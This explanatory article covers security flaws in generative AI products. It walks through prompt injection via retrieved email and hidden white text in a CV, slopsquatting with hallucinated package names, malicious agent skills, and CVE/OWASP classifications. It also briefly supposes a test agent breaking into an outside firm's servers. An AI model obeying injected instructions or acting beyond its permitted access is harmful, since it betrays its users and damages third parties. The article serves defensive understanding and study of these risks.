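# Security Vulnerabilities of Generative AI Products

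## What a generative AI product is made of, and what security means for it

A generative AI product is a service built around a model that produces text, code, images or sound. Familiar examples are chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents. Besides the model, the product includes the web page or app, the login system, the databases and the connections to other services. A security vulnerability in such a product is a flaw that an attacker can use to read or change what they should not, or to stop the product from working. Programmers have dealt with some of these flaws for decades, but others come from the way language models process text.

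### One request through an email assistant

Suppose a user types to the assistant in an email program, "What time is Thursday's meeting with the print shop? Tell them I'll be there." The assistant's software first assembles a prompt, which is all the text or other input that a model receives before it answers.

The system prompt goes at the top. The developer writes it, and the user usually never sees it. In it, the developer might tell the model that it is an email assistant, that it should keep its answers short, and that it can use a calendar and a send-mail function. The user's request comes next. The software also searches the mailbox for messages relevant to the request and copies the best matches into the prompt. This step is retrieval, and engineers call the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Here the best match is an email from the print shop, sent on Monday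 and written by neither the developer nor the user.

The software joins these pieces into one sequence and cuts it into tokens, the units in which a language model handles text. A token may be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. From the whole sequence the model computes a probability for each token that could come next:

P(next token | system prompt, user's request, retrieved email, answer so far)

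The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers put markers between the pieces and train models to give the system prompt more weight, but the print shop's email still enters the same calculation as the developer's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards body, traces many vulnerabilities in language model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this lack of separation by supplying text that the model follows as if it were an instruction.

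The model's output is also only text. If the text is an answer, the software displays it. If it is a tool call, meaning structured text that names a function and fills in its inputs, the software runs the function. A tool is any function outside the model that the model can call this way. So a conventional program, rather than the model itself, sends the reply to the print shop, with whatever permissions the developer gave that program.

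The result of a tool call goes back into the prompt, and the model runs again. The model might check the calendar on one pass, draft the reply on the next and send it on a third. A model that uses tools to work through a task in several steps like this is called an agent. Each pass can bring in more text from outside, and NIST warns that hostile text in that material could hijack the agent and make it take actions the attacker chose.

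### The layers of the product

Something can go wrong at every stage of that request, and also in the work that came before it.

| Layer | In the email assistant | An example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The web text and sample conversations behind the model | Someone plants material that changes how the model behaves, which is data poisoning |
| Model file | The billions of numbers, called weights, that training produced | Someone steals the file or swaps in an altered copy |
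| Prompt | System prompt, request and retrieved email in one sequence | A sentence in the email works as an instruction |
| Retrieval store | The searchable index of the mailbox | A search returns another customer's mail |
| Tools | The calendar and the send-mail function | The send function accepts any recipient without a check |
| Web and cloud software | Login, web page, servers, code libraries | An ordinary bug lets an intruder in without touching the model |

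One company rarely controls all six. As NIST describes, different organisations often handle data collection, training, hosting and application development. A small number of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) support a wide range of products, so a weakness in one model can reach many applications whose developers did not help make that model.

The lower layers are also hard to inspect. Models are usually pre-trained on text from a great many internet sources, then fine-tuned on much smaller sets of written examples and human ratings to curb unwanted behaviour. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. The generative AI companion to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) notes that humans may be unable to vet that much. The firm that sells the email assistant may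 have very little idea what went into the model, even if it knows its own servers thoroughly.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers judge a system by three properties, and the email assistant can lose any of them.

Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can obtain it. Hidden text in the print shop's email breaches confidentiality if it leads the assistant's model to copy the user's bank statement into the reply.

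Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as their rightful owners intended. Suppose a planted message leads the assistant to give the user a false account number for the print shop's invoice. This violates integrity even though no data has leaked, because the answer now serves the attacker. NIST adds that such attacks exploit people's trust in these systems.

Availability means the product works when people need it. An attacker could write an email that sets off a long chain of pointless tool calls whenever the product retrieves it, causing the user's requests to time out.

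In practice, the three properties overlap. The leaked bank statement began as a failure of integrity, because the assistant did something its user had not asked for, and then became a failure of confidentiality. The properties also apply to the product's own parts. NIST includes the integrity of the code, training data and weights, and their confidentiality "when applicable". Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so confidentiality does not apply to those weights.

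For generative AI, NIST adds misuse enablement, an attacker's goal that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. It means getting around the restrictions that the owner placed on the system. A user who gets the email assistant to write a fraudulent letter, against the developer's rules, hasn't read anyone's mail or broken anything. Whether that counts as a security failure depends on whether the developer's rule counts as a security policy.

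### Vulnerability, exploit, patch and trust boundary

The CVE Program, which catalogues vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

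An exploit is the input, program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability or blocks its use. A trust boundary is a place in a system where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and checks belong there. The email assistant has a trust boundary where the print shop's message enters the prompt, and another where the model's output reaches the send function.

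A case from October 2026 shows all four. GitLab, which makes software that developers use to store and manage code, fixed a problem in the AI agent features of its Enterprise Edition. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database, a logged-in user could under certain conditions insert crafted content into an agent's instructions, which could cause commands to run under other users' names. The vulnerability was in how GitLab's software built the agent's conversation context. The crafted content would be an exploit. The trust boundary was between what one user may write and what an agent treats as instructions. GitLab released the patch in versions 19.2.8, 19.3.5 and 19.4.2. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation at the time but rated the potential technical impact as "total".

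A patch protects only the copies of a product that receive it. A provider that hosts the product can patch its own servers for every customer at once. When customers run the software themselves, each must install the new version, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime to find the flaw it fixes. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before the vendor knows of it, and an n-day is one that already has a public patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026), the group attributed the year's rise in exploitation more to fast attacks on high-risk flaws than to a large number of zero-days.

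### The two public catalogues

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability its own number, so that researchers, vendors and customers know they mean the same one. The number for GitLab's vulnerability is CVE-2026-96893. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reported that the non-profit MITRE runs the program with CISA as its sole sponsor. Other authorised organisations assign most of the numbers, and many of them make the affected products, as GitLab does here. Under the CVE Program rules, a number belongs to the vulnerability and not to its fix, so a flaw should get one even if no patch exists.

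CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies types of weakness. CWE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, which is an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, from a vulnerability, which is a specific instance in a specific product. One CWE entry can therefore apply to many CVE records. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, gives examples including CWE-787, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, and CWE-89, or SQL injection, in which a user's input changes a database command.

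GitLab's flaw is classified as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", where LLM stands for large language model. The corresponding entry for output is CWE-1426. It covers products that call a generative model, whose output nobody can directly control, and then fail to check that output properly against their security, content or privacy policy. In the email assistant, CWE-1427 would describe a failure where text enters the prompt, and CWE-1426 a failure where the model's text goes to the screen or the send function. According to the mapping guidance for CWE-1427, reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a jailbreak, or a prompt built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted, may have a different underlying weakness.

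There is disagreement over how much of generative AI CVE should cover. Under the CVE Program rules, a numbering authority may not decide whether to assign a CVE number based only on the type of technology, and artificial intelligence is one of the examples listed. NVIDIA, which makes chips and also publishes models, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks, not models. It says a model's tendency to memorise data and its susceptibility to hostile input are statistical properties that developers have to handle in the design of the application. Similarly, according to CVE Board minutes, the program's AI working group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

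This makes sense, because a developer can change which emails enter a prompt far more easily than they can correct one behavior in a model with billions of weights. But it limits what readers can learn from the catalogue, since a model with no CVE entries may still follow instructions hidden in an email.

The disclosure totals also do not measure danger. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that disclosures for the year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Greig reported that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, but that 141 vulnerabilities were exploited over those eight months. These counts cover all software, not just AI products.

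### Who the attacker may be

An attack on the email assistant could come from four positions, and each gives control over different things.

The user is the most obvious potential attacker. Anyone with an account can type whatever they like, as often as the service allows, and study the replies. A user might want the text of the system prompt, another customer's data or an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse.

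An attacker without an account can still get text to the model by sending an email, or by editing a web page or shared document that the product later retrieves. NIST calls this capability resource control. In this case the user is the victim, and may never notice the text that caused the harm.

Attackers can also tamper with the training data, model files, code libraries or tools that suppliers provide. The attacker may be a dishonest supplier or someone who has broken into an honest one. The assistant's developer can install the altered part in good faith, months before the attack takes effect.

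An attacker in the remaining position watches the network between the user and the service, for example by operating a public Wi-Fi connection. NIST's list of attacker capabilities for generative AI includes control over training data, queries, resources and the model, but not watching the network. Ordinary encryption hides the words of a conversation from this attacker but leaves the timing and approximate size of the messages visible, and a language model that sends its answer a few tokens at a time produces a distinctive pattern of both.

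## How a security vulnerability differs from bias and hallucination

NIST's 2024 profile of generative AI lists information security, confabulation (commonly called hallucination) and harmful bias as three separate risks among twelve. The other nine are easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; dangerous, violent or hateful content; loss of privacy; environmental impacts; unhealthy relations between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance; damage to the integrity of public information; intellectual property infringement; obscene or abusive content; and poorly vetted third-party components.

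NIST defines confabulation as "the production of confidently stated but erroneous or false content". According to NIST, this happens because the models generate text that approximates the statistical distribution of their training data, and likely text can still be false. Harmful bias includes the "amplification and exacerbation of historical, societal, and systemic biases" and differences in how well a model performs for different groups or languages. For example, NIST notes that image generators show too few women and members of racial minorities when users ask for pictures of CEOs, doctors, lawyers and judges.

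The entry for information security covers both attacks that use generative AI and attacks on generative AI itself. It therefore includes a phishing email written with a chatbot as well as a poisoned training set, although only the poisoned training set is a weakness of the product. In a footnote, NIST suggests another way to group the twelve risks, with confabulation and harmful bias under technical malfunctions and information security under human misuse. It adds that some risks fall into more than one group.

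### Three failures of one recruitment assistant

Suppose a logistics company is hiring a warehouse manager. It uses an assistant that reads each CV, gives the applicant a score from 0 to 100 and writes a short summary for the recruiter.

An AI assistant scores two CVs with the same jobs, dates and grades, but gives six points fewer to the one that mentions a women's football club. If the gap recurs across many such pairs, the assistant is biased.

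Another applicant's CV mentions driving forklifts. The summary's claim that he holds a forklift instructor's certificate is a hallucination because the certificate appears nowhere in the CV.

A third applicant adds white text to the white margin of her CV, instructing the model to rank her first. The recruiter can't see the text, but the company's software extracts it and puts it in the prompt with everything else. She receives a score of 97. She has exploited a vulnerability in the product through prompt injection.

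In all three cases the recruiter gets a wrong result that looks like an ordinary one. A score of 97 might come from a strong CV, a hallucinated qualification or hidden text, and she would have to look at the input to find out which.

| Test | Biased score | Invented certificate | Hidden line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the failure need an adversary? | No | No | Yes |
| Whose interest does it serve? | Other groups benefit, usually without anyone having planned it | Whoever happens to gain from the error | The person who wrote the line |
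| Who can repair it? | Mainly the model's developer | The model's developer, or the product's developer by adding checks | Mainly the product's developer, in part |
| Which measurement matters most? | The average gap between groups | The share of summaries with false statements | The worst result an attacker can bring about |

The test is whether a failure needs an adversary to occur, not whether an adversary could cause it. An attacker could deliberately bias the assistant by tampering with its training data. The bias would then be the effect of the attack, and the vulnerability would be whatever let the attacker reach the data.

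Interest matters because an attack has a target. A model may invent a certificate that helps one applicant and an employment gap that hurts the next, but no one chose either outcome. The applicant who hid the line chose hers, and if it works she can use it on other employers or sell it to other applicants. Jailbreaks fit this test less neatly because the user is both the attacker and the recipient of the output, which is one reason people disagree about whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

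The three failures differ least in how they are repaired. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that conventional software vulnerabilities have clear remedies, whereas a problem in a model may require its developer to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose. The logistics company can't do any of this, but it can compare scores across groups and stop using them if it finds a gap. Its supplier could make the software show the line of the CV that supports each qualification, which would expose the invented certificate. The supplier could also discard text that a human reader can't see. But that wouldn't help against an instruction in visible text, so part of this vulnerability remains in the model too.

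### Average case and worst case

Cattell and colleagues illustrate the last test with a spam filter. Users expect the filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use to the vendor. Even thousands of missed emails may only require more training data. A report of an easy way to get any email past the filter is much more serious, even if the filter is very accurate on average.

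The difference follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt to manipulate the recruitment assistant succeeds with probability p. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability of success p = 0.5%, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. Over 200 attempts, the chance that all fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

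Suppose the vendor adds a filter that cuts p to 0.05%. The chance of a success within 200 attempts drops to about 9.5%, but an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts again has a 63% chance. How much the filter helps depends on how easily an attacker can make more attempts. An applicant who can submit only one CV per vacancy will probably give up, while an attacker who sends requests automatically may hardly notice the filter.

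The same formula applies to accidental errors. If the assistant invents a qualification in 0.5% of its summaries, a batch of 200 honest CVs also has a 63% chance of containing at least one invention. But the recruiter still has about 199 correct summaries, and the error affects a random applicant. An attacker who tries 200 inputs can discard the 199 that fail and use the one that works. An average error rate still isn't enough to assess every accidental failure, since Cattell and colleagues note that some outcomes are unacceptable to a developer even once.

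Independence is a strong assumption that often fails. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found this in coding models, which sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of repeating the name, all ten would repeat it only about once in a thousand cases.

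Results like these mean that an average success rate can combine inputs that nearly always work with inputs that never do. Suppose one wording in 200 always manipulates the recruitment assistant and the other 199 never do. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one wording at random and repeats it 200 times has a 0.5% chance of success, not the 63% that independent attempts would give. An attacker who tries each wording once is certain to succeed. Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from failures, which raises p over time, or when the provider notices the attempts and closes the account.

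### Flaw, hazard, incident and vulnerability

People who report problems in AI systems need words for them, and the existing words overlap. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, present a system for reporting such problems and define four terms:

- A *flaw* is a set of conditions or behaviours through which a system can violate a policy, written or unwritten, about safety, security or other undesirable effects of its use.
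- An *incident* is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation.
- A *hazard* is "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident".
- A *vulnerability* is also "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident".

The definitions of hazard and vulnerability differ only in a note on who uses each word. Safety engineers commonly say "hazard", and security professionals say "vulnerability" when they mean threats to software. Neither definition mentions an attacker, so the recruitment assistant's bias is as much a vulnerability as its weakness to hidden text. The CVE Program's definition separates these two flaws because it requires a weakness that someone can exploit.

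Cattell and colleagues observe that many important reports of bias do not meet the accepted definition of a vulnerability, so the established process for reporting vulnerabilities does not cover them. The case for using "flaw" as one broad category begins with this gap. They give the example of a model that an independent auditor has certified as unbiased, but that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, the vendor should have a chance to fix the problem, and the auditor should extend its tests. Security researchers already have a similar process for software.

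Cattell and colleagues define a flaw somewhat differently from FLARE-AI, as "any unexpected model behavior" outside the intent and scope of the model's design. A vendor could exploit this definition by describing a scope so narrow that almost any complaint would fall outside it. To prevent this, they propose adding common but unforeseen uses to the scope and having an independent panel settle disputes.

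The recruiter who sees an undeserved score of 97 can't tell whether a hallucination or an attack produced it, and she shouldn't need to know before she reports it. FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents through the same form and sorts them with a few early questions.

Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at Red Hat, an open-source software company, argue in *Building Trust* (2024) that security and safety should be handled separately, and they place bias under safety. They define security as protecting the system from attackers and safety as preventing the system from harming people. Security work calls for expertise in areas such as cryptography, access control and attacks on machine learning, while safety work draws on philosophy, cognitive science and social media companies' experience with moderating content. They also argue that a vulnerability exists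 from the moment someone codes it into the software or model, whereas a safety hazard can emerge years later as society's expectations change.

Security vulnerabilities and bias also require different evidence. A researcher can demonstrate the hidden-text weakness with one CV, but showing that the assistant is biased takes many matched pairs of CVs and a fair way of choosing them. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that a report of bias may itself be biased, and that a vendor may reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. A security team used to judging working demonstrations may be poorly equipped to settle such disputes.

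These positions are closer than they first appear. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want parallel structures within one risk management programme, and they warn that running the two in isolation would leave some risks unnoticed. They point out that a prompt injection, normally a security matter, can make a model produce toxic content. FLARE-AI separates its reports soon after they arrive. A company could follow both proposals by giving the recruiter one address to write to and having different specialists deal with bias and hidden text. It should not count them together, because a total that mixes bias reports with exploitable weaknesses is a poor measure of how easily an attacker could get in.

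### Invented package names

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package there, and installing one can run whatever code its publisher put inside.

When a coding model hallucinates by recommending a package that doesn't exist, normally the only result is an error message. But an attacker can ask the same model similar questions, collect the names it invents and publish malicious packages under those names. The next developer who follows the model's advice installs the attacker's code. Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security documented the problem in 2023. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) recounts an April 2025 conversation in which Seth Larson suggested the attack's usual name, slopsquatting.

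Spracklen and colleagues carried out the first large study of invented package names, using models from 2023 and 2024. They gave 16 models two sets of prompts, one from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow and one that a language model wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The researchers collected package names from any install commands in the code and by asking each model which packages the code needed, then compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm.

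Of 2.23 million package recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) named packages that didn't exist, using 205,474 different names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Any invented names that attackers had already registered would have counted as real, so the true rates could only have been higher.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026, producing 199,840 responses, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions referred to invented packages, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of responses contained at least one. The best of the newer models did about as well as the best model of 2024. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer did worse than the commercial models. The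 comparison with 2024 is approximate because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models to list packages.

All five models invented 104 names in common, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several providers. Churilov also found that, of 2,282 invented names, someone had registered 25 about six months later, and at least one of those packages contained malware. His list of names common to all five models was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered those names at about the same rate as the unpublished ones, roughly 1%. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect from publication. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

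Rates are much higher for some other models and languages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers eight models and four languages, and all eight models invented packages. Larger versions had rates 16 to 21 percentage points lower than smaller versions from the same family. The smallest DeepSeek model in the study, with 1.3 billion weights, invented 49% of the packages it named in Rust.

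How often a model invents package names also depends on the prompt. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented package names in 0 to 10% of routine tasks, but in 40 to 73% of tasks with prompts meant to bait them into it. The routine figure is relevant to someone choosing a model for everyday work, but it gives little idea of how often the model would invent names if an attacker could influence the prompt.

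An attacker can also induce an error instead of waiting for one to occur spontaneously. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that a malicious "skill", a set of instructions that a coding agent loads to learn a task, can steer the agent towards a package name that the attacker has chosen. The developer would see the same line of code whether the model had hallucinated the name or the attacker had planted it.

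The problem extends beyond packages. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, on web addresses that models invent. In two cases, attackers had registered such addresses, one resembling a national postal service's and the other a bank's. For *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), researchers registered invented names on a marketplace for assistant plug-ins and got their code to run on three production assistants.

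An invented package name is only a hallucination by every test in the table until somebody can register it and a product will install it. Then an adversary can choose the payload and profit from it, and the attack works if even one developer installs the package. The vulnerability is in the product that acts on the name without an adequate check, much like the failure to validate model output described in CWE-1426. The risk is greater with coding agents, which, according to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), run install commands with the developer's own permissions, often with no person approving each command.

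This also affects who can fix it. Model developers can reduce how often models invent package names, but Churilov's figures suggest that the best models have made little progress since 2024. Registries can refuse to let anyone claim certain names. Product developers can put a check between the model and the installer. *YUL* (2026) cites one such check, by Bagmar and Saraf, which blocks install commands that name misspelled, non-existent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. Spracklen and colleagues note that checking whether a package exists isn't enough, because the attacker begins by creating it.

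### Insecure code written by models

A coding assistant can also use real packages and still write a vulnerable program. Three studies from 2026 measured how often this happens, but their numbers need careful interpretation.

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, asked seven models to complete 500 programming tasks each, producing 3,500 pieces of code. The tasks came from five areas where mistakes often cause security problems, including memory allocation, cryptography and handling of user input. Their analyser found at least one vulnerability in 55.8% of the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 48.4%, and GPT-4o the highest, at 62.4%.

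Many of the findings were integer overflows. A program might multiply the number of items by the size of each one to work out how much memory to reserve. If the number is large enough, the product no longer fits in 32 bits and wraps around to a small value. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Blain and Noiseux used Z3, a solver that finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, to search for numbers that would trigger such faults. It succeeded for 1,055 findings.

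A value from Z3 proves that the calculation can overflow. In Blain and Noiseux's example, however, the solver can set the number of items to any 32-bit value, while an attacker may be unable to set it in a real program. They also tested seven vulnerabilities by running the code, and six caused real faults. They founded the company that makes the analyser, and they did not test the most capable models then available. Their tasks were all security-sensitive, so 55.8% is not an estimate for AI-written code in general.

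In a smaller experiment with 50 tasks and five models, adding instructions to follow good security practice lowered the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. But when Blain and Noiseux asked the models to review 89 pieces of faulty code that the models had written, the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. This suggests that a separate review step would catch many of these mistakes, although the experiment doesn't show how often the models would wrongly flag sound code.

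In *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), Morkonda, Selim and Assal tested seven tools from around 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3, on 81 Python tasks. All seven tools produced vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The severity result partly reflects the choice of tasks. The tasks targeted 12 types of weakness, and vulnerabilities were rated by type rather than individually. Eleven of the 12 types were already rated high or critical.

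In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) collected nine scripts from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini of the kind an office worker might request, such as one that sends emails to a list of recipients. They had another AI tool, Claude Code, review the scripts for vulnerabilities. It reported 45, or five per script, which was the most they allowed it to list, so the total can't show how many problems there were. Removing duplicates left 17 types, nine of which appeared in code from all three products. The types range from email header injection to "dead code", which is untidy but not necessarily something an attacker can use.

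The studies give good reason to review AI-written code before using it, but they can't establish whether a human programmer would have done better. Morkonda and colleagues cite one earlier user study in which developers with AI assistants were more likely to write insecure code, and another that found no significant difference.

When a coding assistant writes an insecure program, the vulnerability belongs to the program. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and its tendency to make such mistakes is a flaw that researchers can reasonably measure as an average, as they do with hallucination. If a company ships the program, a CVE record would name the company's product, and the company would have to issue the patch. If an attacker manipulated the assistant into writing the insecure code, the assistant would also have a vulnerability.

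### Agents that break into outside systems

An agent could also do harm with no attacker steering it. Suppose a company tests how well an agent can attack a practice network, but a mistake in the set-up leaves the agent connected to the internet, and it breaks into another firm's servers. The weaknesses in those servers would be vulnerabilities, and perhaps the mistake in the set-up would be too, but the agent's own behaviour would be better described as a flaw, and the break-in as an incident.

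## How these weaknesses compare with conventional software flaws

Most of the vulnerabilities that researchers have recorded in generative AI software are kinds that programmers knew about long before language models existed. Two 2026 studies counted them, one by the type of coding mistake and the other by whether the attacker needed the model.

### Old weaknesses in new software

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the advisory database of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Each advisory describes a vulnerability in a software package and lists the affected versions. The search found 295 advisories, covering 133 packages, that were published between January 2025 and January 2026 and mentioned language models, their vendors or tools for building agents.

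Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness at the code level. Most advisories carry CWE labels, which identify the type of weakness. The most common label was code injection, in which a program runs code that an attacker supplied, with 24 cases. Command injection and unsafe deserialization had 22 each. In unsafe deserialization, a program rebuilds an object from a saved file and runs instructions that someone hid there. The ten most common labels also included cross-site scripting, SQL injection and several ways to exhaust a server's resources.

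Their method made a new class of flaw hard to find, because every CWE label refers to a class already in the catalogue. The catalogue has entries written for language models, including CWE-1426 and CWE-1427, but neither was among the ten most common.

A correct label can also leave out the model's role. One advisory concerns spacy-llm, a package for using language models in text processing. An attacker could run code on the server through the package's prompt templates. The advisory's label is code injection, which doesn't show that prompts were involved. GitHub's advisories have no field for the model's role, so the researchers read the documentation of all 133 packages. They found that 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, 16 often supported such systems, and 33 had little to do with them.

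### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

To see how the model was involved, Shifat and colleagues took a random sample of 100 advisories, leaving out the 33 packages with little connection to language models. They labelled each advisory with categories from the 2025 edition of the *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a list by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August 2026 that renamed one category and reordered most of the others.

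| Place in 2026 | Category | Place in 2025 | What it covers | Advisories in the sample of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 18 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The product reveals confidential or personal data | 17 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The model has more functions, permissions or freedom than it should | 20 |
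| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Models, data, tools or code from elsewhere are compromised | 44 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone manipulates the data that shapes the model's behaviour | 7 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use exhausts computing resources or runs up costs | 17 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output looks credible enough to act on | 0 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Someone extracts the system prompt or other hidden text | 0 |
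| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The numerical index behind a retrieval store has flaws | 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because 37 of the advisories received several labels. Seven combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In these cases, hostile text influences what the model writes, the software passes that output on without checking it, and a tool with too much power acts on it.

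The 44 supply chain labels are weak evidence about how attackers get into finished products. GitHub's database exists to warn developers about packages they build on, so a category for faulty components was bound to be common. The underlying mistakes were ordinary software flaws. Nine of the 44 advisories involved operating system command injection, and six involved a sensitive function that anyone could call without logging in.

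OWASP's list includes misinformation, although it needs no attacker. The invented forklift certificate would belong in this category, as would an invented package name before anyone registers it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the category covers false or unsupported information that could influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. A high place on the list therefore means that practitioners consider a risk to an application serious, not that the risk is a security vulnerability.

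The 2026 edition was the first to compare the practitioners' votes with incidents. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reported that the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote still counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the incident record differed most on misinformation, which was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom used prompt injection, or if companies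 seldom published the cases they found. The choice of databases may also matter, since a collection of AI harms will contain many false answers that no vulnerability database would accept.

### When the attacker needs the model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, examined whether an attack on each vulnerability would work without any action by a language model. They started with 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays people who find vulnerabilities in AI software. They then collected matching records from three public databases and removed duplicates, which left 2,888 vulnerabilities. Five security researchers then read the descriptions, demonstrations and patches.

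Of the 2,888 vulnerabilities, 116 were classified as related to language models. An attacker could exploit 75 of these without involving the model. For example, in Open WebUI, a web interface for chatting with models, an attacker could reach the server's files through an ordinary request to the software. The other 41, or 1.4% of the total, required a model at some step in the attack.

That percentage is probably too low for products built around language models. Huntr also lists general machine learning frameworks, which people use for many other purposes, and the researchers left doubtful cases out of the 41. Of the 116 related vulnerabilities, 35% needed a model. But Ma and colleagues also report that in an earlier dataset of language model supply chain vulnerabilities, only 11 of 1,229 needed one.

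They divided the 41 into five categories. Suppose a bookshop's staff use an assistant to answer questions about orders, and a customer hides an instruction in the delivery notes. The hidden text could do harm in five ways:

- The assistant writes a line of Python to add up some prices, and the software runs it. The hidden text leads the model to write harmful code instead. This category, generated code, had 20 cases.
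- The assistant writes a database query to find an order, and the altered query deletes the order table. There were seven cases of this kind.
- The assistant can issue refunds, and the model chooses the refund tool and fills in the customer's own account. This category also had seven cases.
- The shop's software displays the answer as a web page. The model's answer contains a script, which runs in the employee's browser. There were four such cases.
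- The software reads the structured text of a tool call to find out which function to run. A badly written reader treats part of that text as code. There were three such cases.

Security engineers would recognize the last step of each attack. Four CWE types for injection account for 65.9% of the 41 vulnerabilities, which helps explain why Shifat and colleagues found nothing new in the CWE labels. The model gives attackers a new way to exploit an old mistake, because developers may distrust what customers type but trust what their own assistant writes.

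The databases rate 51.2% of the 41 vulnerabilities as critical, the highest severity level. These ratings mostly reflect how much damage a successful attack could do and how easy it would be. They don't measure how often attacks are attempted. A high share of critical ratings is to be expected, since almost half of the 41 let an attacker run code.

### Why repair agents struggle

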